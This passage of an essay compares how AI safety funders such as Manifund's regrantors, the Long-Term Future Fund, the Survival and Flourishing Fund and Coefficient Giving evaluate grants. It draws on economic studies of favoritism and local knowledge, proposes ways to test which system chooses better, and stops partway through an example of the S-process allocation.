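Bergal tried to add grant evaluators, but the weaker ones made more work for her. They sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or missed a reason one would be bad. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Her experience fits Stein's account of soft information.

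SoGive, a smaller organization, had more success with junior staff, who sat in on calls with applicants and wrote notes for senior colleagues. Every applicant got feedback. But SoGive had 26 applicants, and someone from the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that the method would work with nearly a thousand.

A former manager of the fund said that under this pressure, managers leaned heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. The manager also said the fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists but tended to miss promising people outside those circles. New organizations with large budgets took too long to evaluate, by this account, so the fund favored individuals or relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion. The manager, who had worked within a committee, eventually became skeptical of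 moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, which is the same complaint critics make about regranting.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran into similar trouble in 2026. It expects its part-time evaluators, called recommenders, to spend 30 hours on a round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that his fourth round had more than 200 applications, even after a first filter. He has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and he already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt very short of time. He wrote that nobody can keep that many applications in mind at once and that the process was clearly breaking down. He also thought that the tools, the budget and the applicants were all better than before, and he still viewed the fund positively overall.

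*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) is a harsher post by another recommender in the round, whom commenters call Zach. Mowshowitz thought his specific criticisms were valid. The fund asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach thinks he read none in full because they were so long, and that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Most had never done the job before, and they had little access to what professional grantmakers know about the applicants. Nobody was responsible for following a grantee from year to year.

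Zach also doubted that the grants always matched the recommenders' opinions. Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much each additional dollar would be worth, and the fund's software calculates the grants from these curves. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Zach objected, the recommender raised some of the curves. A commenter who may have been that recommender thought the original figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post.

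Ethan, who runs the organization behind the fund, corrected several points. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and did divide the work among themselves. A bug that had stopped people from finishing the first task affected three applications, and his team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. He also defended the long application form that Zach disliked, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications. He didn't dispute that the number of applications had grown from about 120 to about 200 in a year while the rest of the workload stayed the same.

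Despite all this, Zach guessed that the fund gets more than half the value a better system would get from the same budget. The guess was about grants the fund hadn't yet made, but it suggests that a strained committee can still choose fairly well.

### Hours per grant

Nobody has published the time that each kind of funder spends on a grant, but a rough estimate is possible.

If six managers at the Long-Term Future Fund each worked three to ten hours a week for 50 weeks in the year to March 2023, they would have had a combined 1 to 3.5 hours per application, or 3 to 11 hours per grant made. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had six recommenders in the main part of its 2026 round. They had a combined 54 minutes per application if each worked 30 hours, or about 2.7 hours if each worked 90.

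Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to give away more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Its technical AI safety grants averaged about $785,000 in 2025, so $30 million to $100 million would fund 38 to 127 grants of that size. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the grantmaker would have 16 to 52 hours per grant, including time spent on strategy and rejected proposals.

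Manifund's 13 regrantors made 146 grants during the 15-month 2025 cycle. If each worked the five hours a month that Manifund would like, they spent just under seven hours per grant on average.

| Funder | Hours per grant made | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 16 to 52 | Three months promised in its open call, 12 days in one urgent case |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 to 11 | 29 days (median) |
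| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 1 to 3 per application | Five months from the deadline |
| Manifund's regrantors | About 7 | Payment in under a week, when necessary, once a regrantor agrees |

On these figures, Coefficient investigates each grant more thoroughly than a regrantor does, but the part-time committees probably don't. Coefficient's advantage may be shrinking, since it has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can complete more of them. But because their grants are so small, regrantors would have spent about seven times as many hours per million dollars as a Coefficient grantmaker who gives away $30 million a year.

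The hours spent evaluating a grant are also a poor measure of what the evaluator knows. A regrantor who has mentored a student for months may need only an hour to decide whether to fund them, and Mowshowitz likewise already knew something about the applicants he had evaluated in earlier rounds.

In a comment on Coefficient's recruiting post, an occasional recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why longer investigations are needed at all. That fund brings in people for a month or two, and they give millions to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

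The team leader answered that many of the fund's choices were previous Coefficient grantees that Coefficient was happy to support generously, and that such groups could still have budget gaps because Coefficient can't re-examine each one every few months. The new staff would spend most of their time working out which organizations are missing and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than responding to applications. This is a good case for using full-time grantmakers to create new projects, but it gives less reason to think that they choose better among the requests that a regrantor or a committee would see.

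The Survival and Flourishing Fund's five months is the longest of these decision times, and a researcher without savings may not be able to wait. The fund makes up for some of the delay with speculation grants, which individuals approve. They approved more than $8 million of these grants in April and May 2026. The fund's quick decisions therefore come from the part of it that most resembles regranting.

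People who have worked in both systems don't agree on which is better. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger both left the Long-Term Future Fund and later became regrantors at Manifund. Bergal mentioned Gleave as an example and saw this as a difference in how people like to work. Gooen preferred the fund's method of averaging votes, which also picked the best projects in the earlier screening example. But by 2023 only one manager and the chair looked at most applications, so the fund rarely used the method Gooen preferred.

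Oliver Habryka has helped give away more than $150 million through the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programs. He helped lead the Long-Term Future Fund in the rounds that Sempere reviewed. His new platform, Lightcone Commons, keeps several evaluators but lets each ignore applications outside their field. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, planned to skip anything outside his core interests by default. Applicants should get a closer reading from people who know their subject, but fewer people will read each application. The first round was meant to produce recommendations within two months of the application deadline. Each evaluator earns 2 percent of the money that follows their advice, so they earn more if they recommend spending more.

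## Controlled studies of local knowledge and favoritism in other fields

Economists have studied how much an evaluator's closeness to an applicant improves decisions in other fields and how much it distorts them. The two effects are hard to separate because a professor who promotes a former student may know that the student is excellent or may just want to help. Researchers can distinguish them if the funding or the evaluators are assigned at random and the applicants' quality can be measured later. Most of the studies below come close to meeting both conditions, but none concerns AI safety.

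### Neighbors who ranked one another's businesses

The study closest to regranting took place in Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in western India. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses which of their neighbors would make the best use of a $100 grant. The owners typically earned about $2.50 a day, and many were tailors, hairdressers or grocers.

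Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) described the design in an earlier version of the paper. They put 1,345 owners into 274 groups of about five neighbors. Members knew one another well, and two thirds had a relative or close friend in the group. Each owner sat behind a screen and rated how much a grant would increase each member's profits. The researchers then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners, which let them test whether highly rated owners gained more from a grant or would have done just as well without one.

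On average, a grant raised monthly profits by 9.4 percent of its value. For owners whom their neighbors had ranked in the top third, the increase was 24 to 30 percent. In the other two thirds, profits were statistically indistinguishable between owners who received a grant and those who did not. Giving grants only to the top third would therefore have roughly tripled the return.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced these findings, which also held when they treated extreme values differently. But the estimates are imprecise. The profit gap between the top and bottom thirds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40 percentage points a month. Owners also reported their own profits. Those in the top third worked longer hours after winning, though their returns were still about 23 percent after Hussam and colleagues subtracted the value of that work.

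A funder without any contacts in Amravati could have used a survey instead. A statistical model that used facts such as education, income and past profits picked out a top third with returns of about 26 percent a month, slightly more than the 24 percent for the neighbors' top third. Using both kinds of information gave 38 percent, so neighbors knew things that a detailed survey missed, though they didn't outperform it on their own. These are the corrected figures from Hussam, Rigol and Roth's *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2021), to which they added a note in 2023. Masetto and Ubfal had found a coding error in this part of the study, and correcting it changed the result. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), a column about the early results, had called the neighbors far more effective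 than methods based on business characteristics.

The survey had an advantage that an AI safety funder wouldn't have. The researchers used the experiment's own results to determine which facts mattered, after hundreds of people had received grants and reported their profits. The neighbors made their predictions before the grants were given. A foundation that wants to predict which physics graduates will become good safety researchers has no such data, so it has to rely on somebody's judgment.

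The appendix is less encouraging for regranting, because it shows that the rankings worked well by combining several people's opinions. Each extra point on the five-point scale predicted 673 rupees (about $11) more in monthly profit from the grant when the rating was an average of four neighbors' opinions, but only 91 rupees when it came from one neighbor. Single opinions vary more than averages, which explains part of the difference, but a lone neighbor was still a much weaker guide. A regrantor who decides alone has the same disadvantage unless they investigate far more than a neighbor who spends a few minutes on a ranking.

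Hussam and colleagues also asked each group who among them had the best information. When at least three members named the same person, that person's rankings were no more accurate than anyone else's. An early draft suggested that these people might be 40 percent more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and disappeared in the later analysis. Programs choose regrantors partly because others say they know the field and its people, but in Amravati that kind of reputation didn't predict more accurate rankings.

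### When the rankings affected who got money

The neighbors rated one another's returns before anyone told them that the rankings might affect the lottery, so the threefold improvement comes from people who had little reason to lie. A regrantor's opinion, by contrast, always decides who gets money.

Hussam and colleagues tested how a reward affects accuracy using a second set of rankings, about income, assets and profits. They told half the groups that the highest-ranked person would get extra lottery tickets. These groups' averaged rankings were 30 percent less accurate than those of groups who thought they were only helping with research. If money had weakened the predictions about grants by the same proportion, the top third would have returned roughly 20 to 24 percent a month, still more than twice the average.

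It is less clear that favoritism caused the decline. When owners reported privately and without pay, they ranked relatives about half a place higher than other people if nothing was at stake, and about a third of a place higher if money was at stake. For close friends, the advantage fell from a third of a place to almost nothing. These figures don't support the VoxDev column's report that people favored family and friends more when their answers affected the grants. People seem to have favored relatives even when nothing was at stake. Hussam and colleagues suggested another explanation for the decline. The extra tickets went to whoever ranked highest on income, assets or profits, so some owners may have moved up poorer neighbors who needed the grant more.

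The team tried two remedies. In some groups, members had to show one another their rankings, and the team paid some groups for honest answers. The table shows how closely the averaged rankings matched the facts, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Private, unpaid | Public, unpaid | Private, paid | Public, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Grants at stake | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

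With grants at stake, payment more than doubled the accuracy of private rankings, while reporting in public had almost no effect. About two thirds of the loss of accuracy came from the groups that reported in public without pay. Each figure is based on only about 34 groups, so some of this pattern may be chance. But Hussam and colleagues considered a plausible explanation, which is that when money is at stake, the audience includes relatives who hope to benefit as well as neighbors who want a fair ranking.

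Manifund relies on public explanations, which its regrantors post for every grant. The comparison with Amravati isn't exact, because a regrantor's readers include donors and critics who want nothing from the regrantor. Regrantors also don't have to publish their refusals, so they can turn down a friend quietly. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that public explanations alone prevent favoritism.

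The payments are more interesting for AI safety because nobody had to measure results to calculate them. Owners ranked their neighbors and also predicted how the others would rank them. If people expect 30 percent of the group to put Asha first but 50 percent do, the formula rewards those who put her first, because that answer was more common than predicted. Someone who sincerely thinks Asha is best has probably noticed something that others noticed too, so naming her is likely to earn the reward. Hussam and colleagues didn't explain the formula to the owners, and told them only that honest people would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, two thirds of a day's wage. The payments for the question about returns came to less than 1 percent of the value of the grants.

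A regranting program could copy this by having several regrantors rate the same applicants. But the method requires several people who each know something about the applicant, so it would work best for well-known researchers, who need it least. Donors most want regrantors who know applicants nobody else knows. The method could also reward regrantors for repeating opinions already common in Berkeley.

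### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

Regrantors often know applicants through research rather than as neighbors. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, panels of scientists judge proposals, and some panelists work on the same topics as the applicants. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined how this overlap affects their decisions, counting a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

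Permanent panel members have more influence than temporary ones. Li compared applicants cited by permanent members with applicants cited by temporary members. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that the two groups were of similar quality, so differences in their success should reflect the reviewers' influence. To measure the quality of proposals, including rejected ones, Li counted citations to articles that matched a proposal's text and came out within about a year, too soon for the grant to have paid for much of the work.

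Close reviewers were both biased and better informed. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* describes an early draft in which each additional permanent member who worked in the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3 percent. Panels with close reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In the published paper, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

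In the earlier screening example, a lenient acquaintance's grants were slightly worse on average than a stranger's, because the leniency outweighed the knowledge. In Li's estimate, the knowledge slightly outweighs the leniency. NIH applicants usually have years of publications that any reviewer can read, so a close reviewer's private knowledge adds less than it would for a student with no record. The tie Li measures is also weak, since someone can cite a paper without ever meeting its author, whereas regrantors may share an office or a house with the people they fund.

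Li also worried that researchers who expect panels to be biased against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications, or stay out of science altogether. A study of submitted proposals can't measure this. Regranting could discourage outsiders in the same way if they believe that regrantors fund only people they know, even if every grant to an acquaintance is a good one.

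Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues designed a grant competition to test how the distance between a proposal and a reviewer's expertise affects scores. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which people scored proposals near their own expertise more harshly. Specialists may notice more problems, and they can't favor a colleague when the proposal has no name on it. This suggests that the favoritism Li found comes less from knowing the subject than from wanting particular people or fields to succeed. Regrantors can't benefit from blind review, because the case for regranting depends on knowing who the applicant is.

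### Advisers, co-authors and looser acquaintances

Citing someone's work is a weak tie compared with being their PhD student, and candidates for professorships in Spain sometimes faced a committee that included their own adviser. From 2002 to 2006, academics there had to pass a competitive national exam to become associate or full professors, and a lottery chose the committee members from the eligible professors in each field. Conflict-of-interest rules were seldom enforced. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) used the lottery to compare candidates who happened to draw someone they knew with similar candidates who didn't.

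In an earlier version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2013) estimated that having an adviser or co-author on the evaluation committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. If output followed a bell curve, this would give a median candidate the same chance as an unconnected candidate at the 84th percentile. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, had a quarter of that effect, equivalent to moving the median candidate to about the 60th percentile.

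A large advantage could still be deserved if advisers recognized talent that others overlooked. Zinovyeva and Bagues therefore looked at how much research the candidates produced in the years after the exams. They concluded that for advisers, colleagues and co-authors, bias outweighed any gain in information. Weaker ties may have improved the choices.

This raises a concern about regranting, because Manifund's model case is a mentor who funds a former student, and mentors are the closest counterparts in AI safety to the Spanish advisers. However, Spanish candidates, like NIH applicants, had publication records that anyone could read, whereas a mentor in AI safety may be the only person who has watched a newcomer to the field work. A professorship can also last for decades, while a first regrant typically pays for a few months. Mentors in AI safety should therefore have more useful knowledge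 than Spanish advisers, and their mistakes should do less harm, but nothing suggests that they are less inclined to favor their students.

*Promotion through Connections* reanalyzes the same exams with a method that may suit AI safety better because it doesn't require a later measure of quality. The method distinguishes favors from private information by their different effects on evaluators' decisions. If evaluators do favors, connected candidates succeed more often than their records predict. If evaluators have private information, connected candidates' results also become harder to predict from their records, because some succeed despite a weak record and others fail despite a strong one. The Spanish data showed signs of both.

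The method works only under certain assumptions about how favors and information vary with a candidate's record. It also requires results for every candidate considered, including those who failed. A committee with an application form could collect this data, but Manifund's ledger shows only the successes.

### An Indian bank and a German club

Lending provides a clearer test, because a bank finds out whether the borrower repays. Two well-known studies of lending reached opposite conclusions about closeness.

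Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, studied an Indian bank that regularly moved its officers between branches. Whether borrowers shared a religion or caste with their officer therefore changed over time, for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. When an officer from the same group arrived, new lending to that group rose by 6.5 percent and the number of new borrowers by 5.7 percent, according to the American Economic Association (2017). These borrowers were also less likely to pay late or default, which suggests that the increase was not just favoritism.

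Other details suggest that officers knew more about people from their own group. Officers asked these borrowers for less collateral and varied the sizes of their loans more. An officer who simply liked the group would have had no particular reason to distinguish more sharply among its members. These borrowers also kept repaying better after the officer had left, so embarrassment about letting the officer down can't fully explain their good record.

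In *Rent Seeking in Elite Networks*, Haselmann, Schoenherr and Vig (2018) found the reverse in Germany. They studied an elite service club with about 400 branches, whose members included bankers and heads of local firms. Bankers directed extra credit to firms in their network, and the firms mostly didn't invest it but increased payments to shareholders or, in small firms, to the chief executive. In an interview with Büsser, *Elite Networks Negatively Affect Credit Allocation in Germany*, Haselmann explained that state-owned banks lent more within the club than private banks did and earned significantly lower returns on those loans.

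The studies' results may differ partly because the ties were of different kinds. Two people of the same caste may share customs and ways of judging character without ever having met, while club members see each other regularly and can return favors for years. The Indian officers also expected to move on, so they had less time to build up favors than the German bankers, who belonged to a lasting local circle. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

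Haselmann and colleagues did find evidence that incentives matter. Bankers whose interests were weakly tied to the bank's lent the most to fellow members. A private bank's shareholders benefit when it makes more money, so they have a reason to watch for bad loans. State-owned banks answer to local politicians and pursue several goals at once, which makes a poor loan easier to excuse. AI safety funders are more like the state-owned banks in this respect, because their donors want less risk from AI and a funder can plausibly argue that almost any grant in the field contributes to that.

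### Program directors who can overrule reviewers

The studies so far are about closeness, but regranting also gives one person the power to decide. The US energy research agency ARPA-E does something similar. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms and have considerable freedom to recommend projects instead of following reviewers' scores, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

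Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with the proposals that ordinary peer review would have funded. The directors tended to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, as Sah and Stiglitz's models would predict. They also seemed to prefer ones the reviewers called "creative".

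The comparison shows which proposals individuals choose, but not whether the disputed projects were better. A proposal may divide experts because it is original or because only some of them have noticed a serious flaw. The directors were also not randomly assigned to ARPA-E. People who take a temporary job at an agency for unconventional energy research may like risk more than the average reviewer, and the agency wants them to take risks.

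ARPA-E also differs from regranting in ways that should make individual discretion safer. Its directors see outside experts' reviews before they decide, so they know which objections they are overruling. A Manifund regrantor usually has to find an expert, and may be too busy to do so. ARPA-E's directors also design the programs and actively manage the projects they select, which *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes as a central part of the agency's model. Manifund's part-time regrantors have much less time to manage projects. The ARPA-E results are therefore stronger evidence for giving individuals discretion after others have reviewed a proposal than for giving it to people who work alone.

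### Which conditions regrantors meet

Taken together, the studies suggest that closeness can help or hurt depending on the tie.

| Setting | Tie | How researchers judged the choice | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amravati | Neighbors, including relatives | Profits after a random grant | Helped, probably less with money at stake |
| NIH | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Later citations | Helped slightly |
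| Spanish exams | Adviser, colleague or co-author | Later research | Hurt |
| Spanish exams | Looser academic acquaintance | Later research | May have helped |
| Indian bank | Same religion or caste | Repayment | Helped |
| German club | Fellow member | Returns on the loans | Hurt |

Closeness mostly helped when evaluators could understand an applicant without feeling obligated to them. Regrantors have many such ties. Joel Becker heard about Sean Peters from colleagues who admired Peters's research, a connection similar to a reviewer having cited an applicant. But people in AI safety often have several ties to each other, and a grantee may be a regrantor's former student, co-author and housemate. In the Spanish exams, the first two of these ties would have been enough reason to distrust the evaluator's vote.

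For such grants, a program could let a mentor describe a former student in detail but leave the decision to another regrantor with no close tie to either of them. The second regrantor should expect the description to be too kind and ask for specific examples of the student's work. This would take another hour or two, so it makes sense only for larger grants.

Regrantors have less of a personal stake in the outcome. A private bank loses money on a bad loan, and in Amravati a fairly small payment made people's rankings more accurate. Hussam and colleagues also cited a study in Chile, in which loan officers held back useful recommendations of their best borrowers unless their pay rewarded them for it. A regrantor who gives away other people's money loses none of their own if a grant fails. Self-funded regrantors spend their own money, but they don't get it back if the project succeeds, so spending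 it makes them careful only if they care about the result.

Most regrantors in AI safety seem to care a lot about reducing the risks, and they want to keep their reputations and perhaps get another budget. These motives may influence them more than a small bonus would. But they can still favor their friends, because they can sincerely believe that a friend's project is important. The German bankers may also have thought well of their friends' firms. The private banks were protected by an owner who would eventually notice the losses.

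A default shows that a bank misallocated its capital, as an Ideas for India column on the Indian study pointed out, but AI safety donors can't notice losses this way. Nobody can say within a year, or perhaps ever, how much an interpretability paper reduced the danger from AI. Citations, later grants and jobs at well-known labs are easier to count, but friends of the regrantor may supply all three. If the people who later judge a project belong to the same circle as the regrantor who funded it, their approval is a weak check on favoritism.

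Some of what regrantors know can be checked fairly quickly, though. A mentor may claim that a student works hard, learns fast and finishes things. After six months, anyone can see whether the student wrote the code, ran the experiments and answered criticism sensibly. Knowing the student personally should also help most with these questions, since an outsider can't easily judge a stranger's persistence. The value of the student's research agenda is much harder to check, and the mentor may have supplied that agenda.

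This favors small first grants to unknown people, with someone else deciding on renewal. The regrantor uses private knowledge to make the first grant, and by the time a larger sum is at stake, a stranger can read the person's work. It gives much less support to a single regrantor's $200,000 grant to a colleague's established organization, where the tie is stronger, the organization's record is already public, and the main uncertainty is whether its research is valuable.

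## Why there is no rigorous comparison, and what one would take

In Amravati, researchers could give out grants by lottery and then compare profits. AI safety projects rarely make profits, and nobody has run a study comparing regrantors with a central funder. Some of the obstacles are practical, and a determined donor could remove them.

### Different pools, shared grantees and missing records

Regrantors and central funders choose from different pools of projects, which can make either look like a better judge than it is. A committee as accurate as the screeners in the earlier example would accept 70 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. If only a tenth of its applicants had good projects, 28 percent of its grants would go to good ones. A regrantor whose contacts brought in equal numbers of good and bad projects could reach 50 percent by choosing at random. A donor might reasonably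 prefer the regrantor, but that record would come entirely from good contacts, and it would get worse if a bigger budget forced the regrantor to look beyond them.

Giving both kinds of funder the same applications would isolate their judgment, but it would also remove the advantage that supporters of regranting care about most, which is hearing about people who never apply. A fair study therefore needs separate tests of how well funders find projects and how well they choose among them.

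The two systems also fund many of the same projects. Forethought, Lightcone, PIBBSS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism were among the 20 largest projects in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $3.2 million for the same four. If Tarbell's journalists do excellent work in 2028, both funders can claim the success. Funders even support each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $90,000 for Manifund itself, and a year earlier the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $564,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

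A grant's results take years to appear, and the funder may have closed by then. Regrantors first backed Timaeus three years before the merger that Manifund now celebrates, and the Future Fund lasted less than a year.

Even when results arrive, grantmakers disagree about their value. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 12 evaluators had access to the same applications. The fund recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, although at least two of the evaluators publicly disendorsed the grant. The funding platform Lightcone Commons warns on its website, *The commons without the tragedy*, that there are "very few reliable proxies" for a grant's quality and even fewer that are difficult to game. Manifund usually uses later funding as its proxy, but this mostly measures what larger funders like.

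Rejected applicants are the hardest to study. Manifund's ledger leaves them out, and people who gave up on AI safety after a rejection have little reason to answer a survey about it. Without such records, people rely on memory. In the 2021 forum thread *What are some success stories of grantmakers beating the wider EA community?*, one participant guessed that perhaps 10 to 30 percent of donors who try to beat the larger funders succeed. Checking that guess would require counting the donors who tried and failed, who rarely make their failures public.

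Nobody has much reason to pay for better evidence either, because a donor who funds a good comparison covers the whole cost, while every other donor can use the result for free.

### How many grants a comparison needs

Suppose that 3 percent of one system's grants are hits and 4.5 percent of the other's are. Getting 50 percent more hits would be a big advantage for a donor with millions to give. A researcher would need about 2,500 grants from each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, while accepting a 5 percent risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems.

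| Hit rates | Grants needed from each system |
|---|---|
| 3% and 4.5% | 2,500 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
| 3% and 8% | 325 |

Manifund had recorded 331 regrants by July 2026. At its 2025 cycle's rate of about 117 a year, it would reach 2,500 around 2045. A researcher could instead compare all 331 with the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants. If the true hit rates were 6 percent for the regrantors and 3 percent for the fund, the comparison would have about a 65 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the regrantors' rate were 4.5 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent.

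Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat every grant as an independent test. A few regrantors made many of the 331 regrants, which went to only 201 projects. An evaluation of the small regrants in the 2025 cycle, for example, would largely measure how well Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen choose grants.

Counting hits also treats them all as equal. If a few are worth far more than the rest, comparing average value is even harder. Suppose two equally good funders make 300 grants each. Both get nine ordinary hits, and every grant also has a one-in-300 chance of being a giant success worth 100 ordinary hits. Each funder then has a 37 percent chance of no giant successes, a 37 percent chance of one, and a 26 percent chance of more. The two funders will have different numbers of giant successes about 69 percent of the time. If one has a single giant success and the other has none, the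 luckier funder will seem to have done 12 times as much good.

A study that measured a more common outcome would need far fewer grants. Detecting a difference between 40 and 60 percent of grantees still working in AI safety after two years would take only about 97 grantees from each system. But staying in the field is a much weaker sign of value than a hit.

### Whitfill's three experiments

Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June 2022 update by Beckstead and colleagues, asked how much causal inference the Future Fund was planning and suggested three methods. All three require someone to assess applications a few years later, including those the fund rejected.

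One method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares projects just above a funding cutoff with projects just below it. If the cutoff is 2.5, an applicant who scores 2.6 is probably much like one who scores 2.4. If the funded group later does much better, the money is the likely reason. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022) credit the method to Thistlethwaite and Campbell, who introduced it in 1960 for cases where researchers can't assign a treatment at random.

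The Long-Term Future Fund's scores could support such a study. The fund raised its cutoff in July 2023, which allows a second comparison, because an application that averaged 2.7 was funded before the change but not after. A researcher would have to check whether managers who knew the cutoff scored their favorites higher to get them over it. If they did, suspiciously many scores would fall just above the cutoff, and those projects would differ from the ones just below.

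The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is similar to a list of near misses. It gives the recommendations that went beyond the available money. But the fund publishes them so that other donors will fund the projects, and if they do, the comparison is no longer between funded and unfunded projects.

A cutoff study measures how funding affects borderline projects at one funder. It can't show whether that funder's best grants are better than a regrantor's, and it can't be run on regrantors because they have no scores or cutoff.

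Whitfill also proposed using random assignment of grantmakers, as economists do with judges. When a court assigns cases by lot, the defendants who get a lenient judge resemble those who get a strict one, so later differences between them show the effect of leniency. Whitfill thought the same method could show whether, for example, grantmakers who prefer larger grants get better results.

The Future Fund chose partly at random who got budgets, but the method used with judges requires applicants to be assigned at random too. A funder could randomly send half of its applications to single regrantors and half to a committee to test how well each chooses. To test how well people find projects, it could randomize who gets a budget. If Manifund raised enough for only half of the 34 people on its 2026 wish list, it could choose that half by lot and ask the others to send suggestions to a central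 staff. With 17 people in each group, though, only a very large difference would be detectable, about one standard deviation in whatever the study measured.

Whitfill's remaining idea was to approve some grants at random. This gives the cleanest evidence because only chance separates the funded applicants from the rejected ones. The funder should also lose little if it randomizes only the applications it can't decide about. At the Future Fund, about 390 of the 1,700 open-call applications were borderline, with scores of at least four but less than six out of ten from the first reviewer. A lottery would have saved some of the time staff spent on borderline cases. Funding 100 of these applications at $30,000 each would have cost $3 million and left at least 100 similar applicants for comparison.

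Regrantors could hold lotteries too. Someone with money for three grants could name six candidates and pick three at random. Many regrantors would dislike telling a former student that they had lost the draw, and the delay would take away some of the speed that makes regranting attractive.

Researchers could also use such lotteries to answer the question about counterfactual impact fairly quickly, by waiting a year and counting how many of the losing candidates had found money elsewhere. They would not have to judge the research or wait for a major success. If other funders had supported 70 percent of the committee's losing candidates and only 40 percent of the regrantors', 42 losing candidates from each system would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

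### Blind judges and recorded forecasts

Donors who don't want to wait could pay outsiders to judge old grants. A researcher would take grants of similar size, date and subject from both systems, remove the funders' names, and give several judges a description of what each grantee had promised and later produced. If judges score results on a scale, about 175 projects from each system would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so Manifund's 201 projects would be just about enough.

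If three judges each spent two hours on every one of 350 projects, the work would take 2,100 hours and cost $210,000 at $100 an hour. That is about 4 percent of everything Manifund's regrantors had given by July 2026, but it would be a trivial expense for Coefficient Giving.

Judges who know the field would recognize Timaeus or Apollo even if the researcher removed identifying details, while outside judges would be less partial but might not understand the work. A ten-point scale would also put a rare, huge success only a few points above a decent project. That compression makes the statistics easier, but it partly ignores the huge successes, which donors care about most. Judges also can rate what a project achieved, but not what would have happened without the grant.

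Grantmakers could also write down forecasts before they pay. A commenter on the *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* (2021) praised an explicit prediction about a grant to Giving Green, a group that recommends climate charities. The commenter thought other fund managers should do the same. An AI safety regrantor, for example, might predict an 80 percent chance that a student will publish a paper within a year.

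A good forecasting record alone wouldn't prove much, since the regrantor might pick easy questions. It would help to have an outsider forecast the same result from the written proposal. Each forecast's error would be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the regrantor gives an 80 percent chance that a student will publish, and the outsider gives 50 percent. The regrantor's error is 0.04 if the student publishes and 0.64 if not, while the outsider's is 0.25 either way. The difference in average error over a hundred grants would show how much the regrantors' soft information helps them predict, at least for results that anyone can check. Foundation staff could answer the same kinds of questions about their own grants.

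### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already records much of the data that a comparison would need. In its S-process (short for "simulation process"), each recommender draws curves showing how much each additional dollar to an applicant would be worth. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money. On each turn, a recommender's next bit of money goes to the applicant for whom it would be worth the most according to that recommender's curves, given what each applicant has received so far.

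The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which disagreements to talk about, and revise their curves until the last meeting. The donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money is allocated according to each person's advice. The donor can also adjust the final grants.

Taking turns gives different results from averaging. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $60,000 to allocate among three projects. Ana loves project X, Ben loves project Z, and each sees no value in the other's favorite. Both mildly like project Y.

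| Value per dollar | First $20,000 | Next $20,000 | Last $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, to Ana | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Z, to Ben | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Y, to either | 6 | 5 | 4 |

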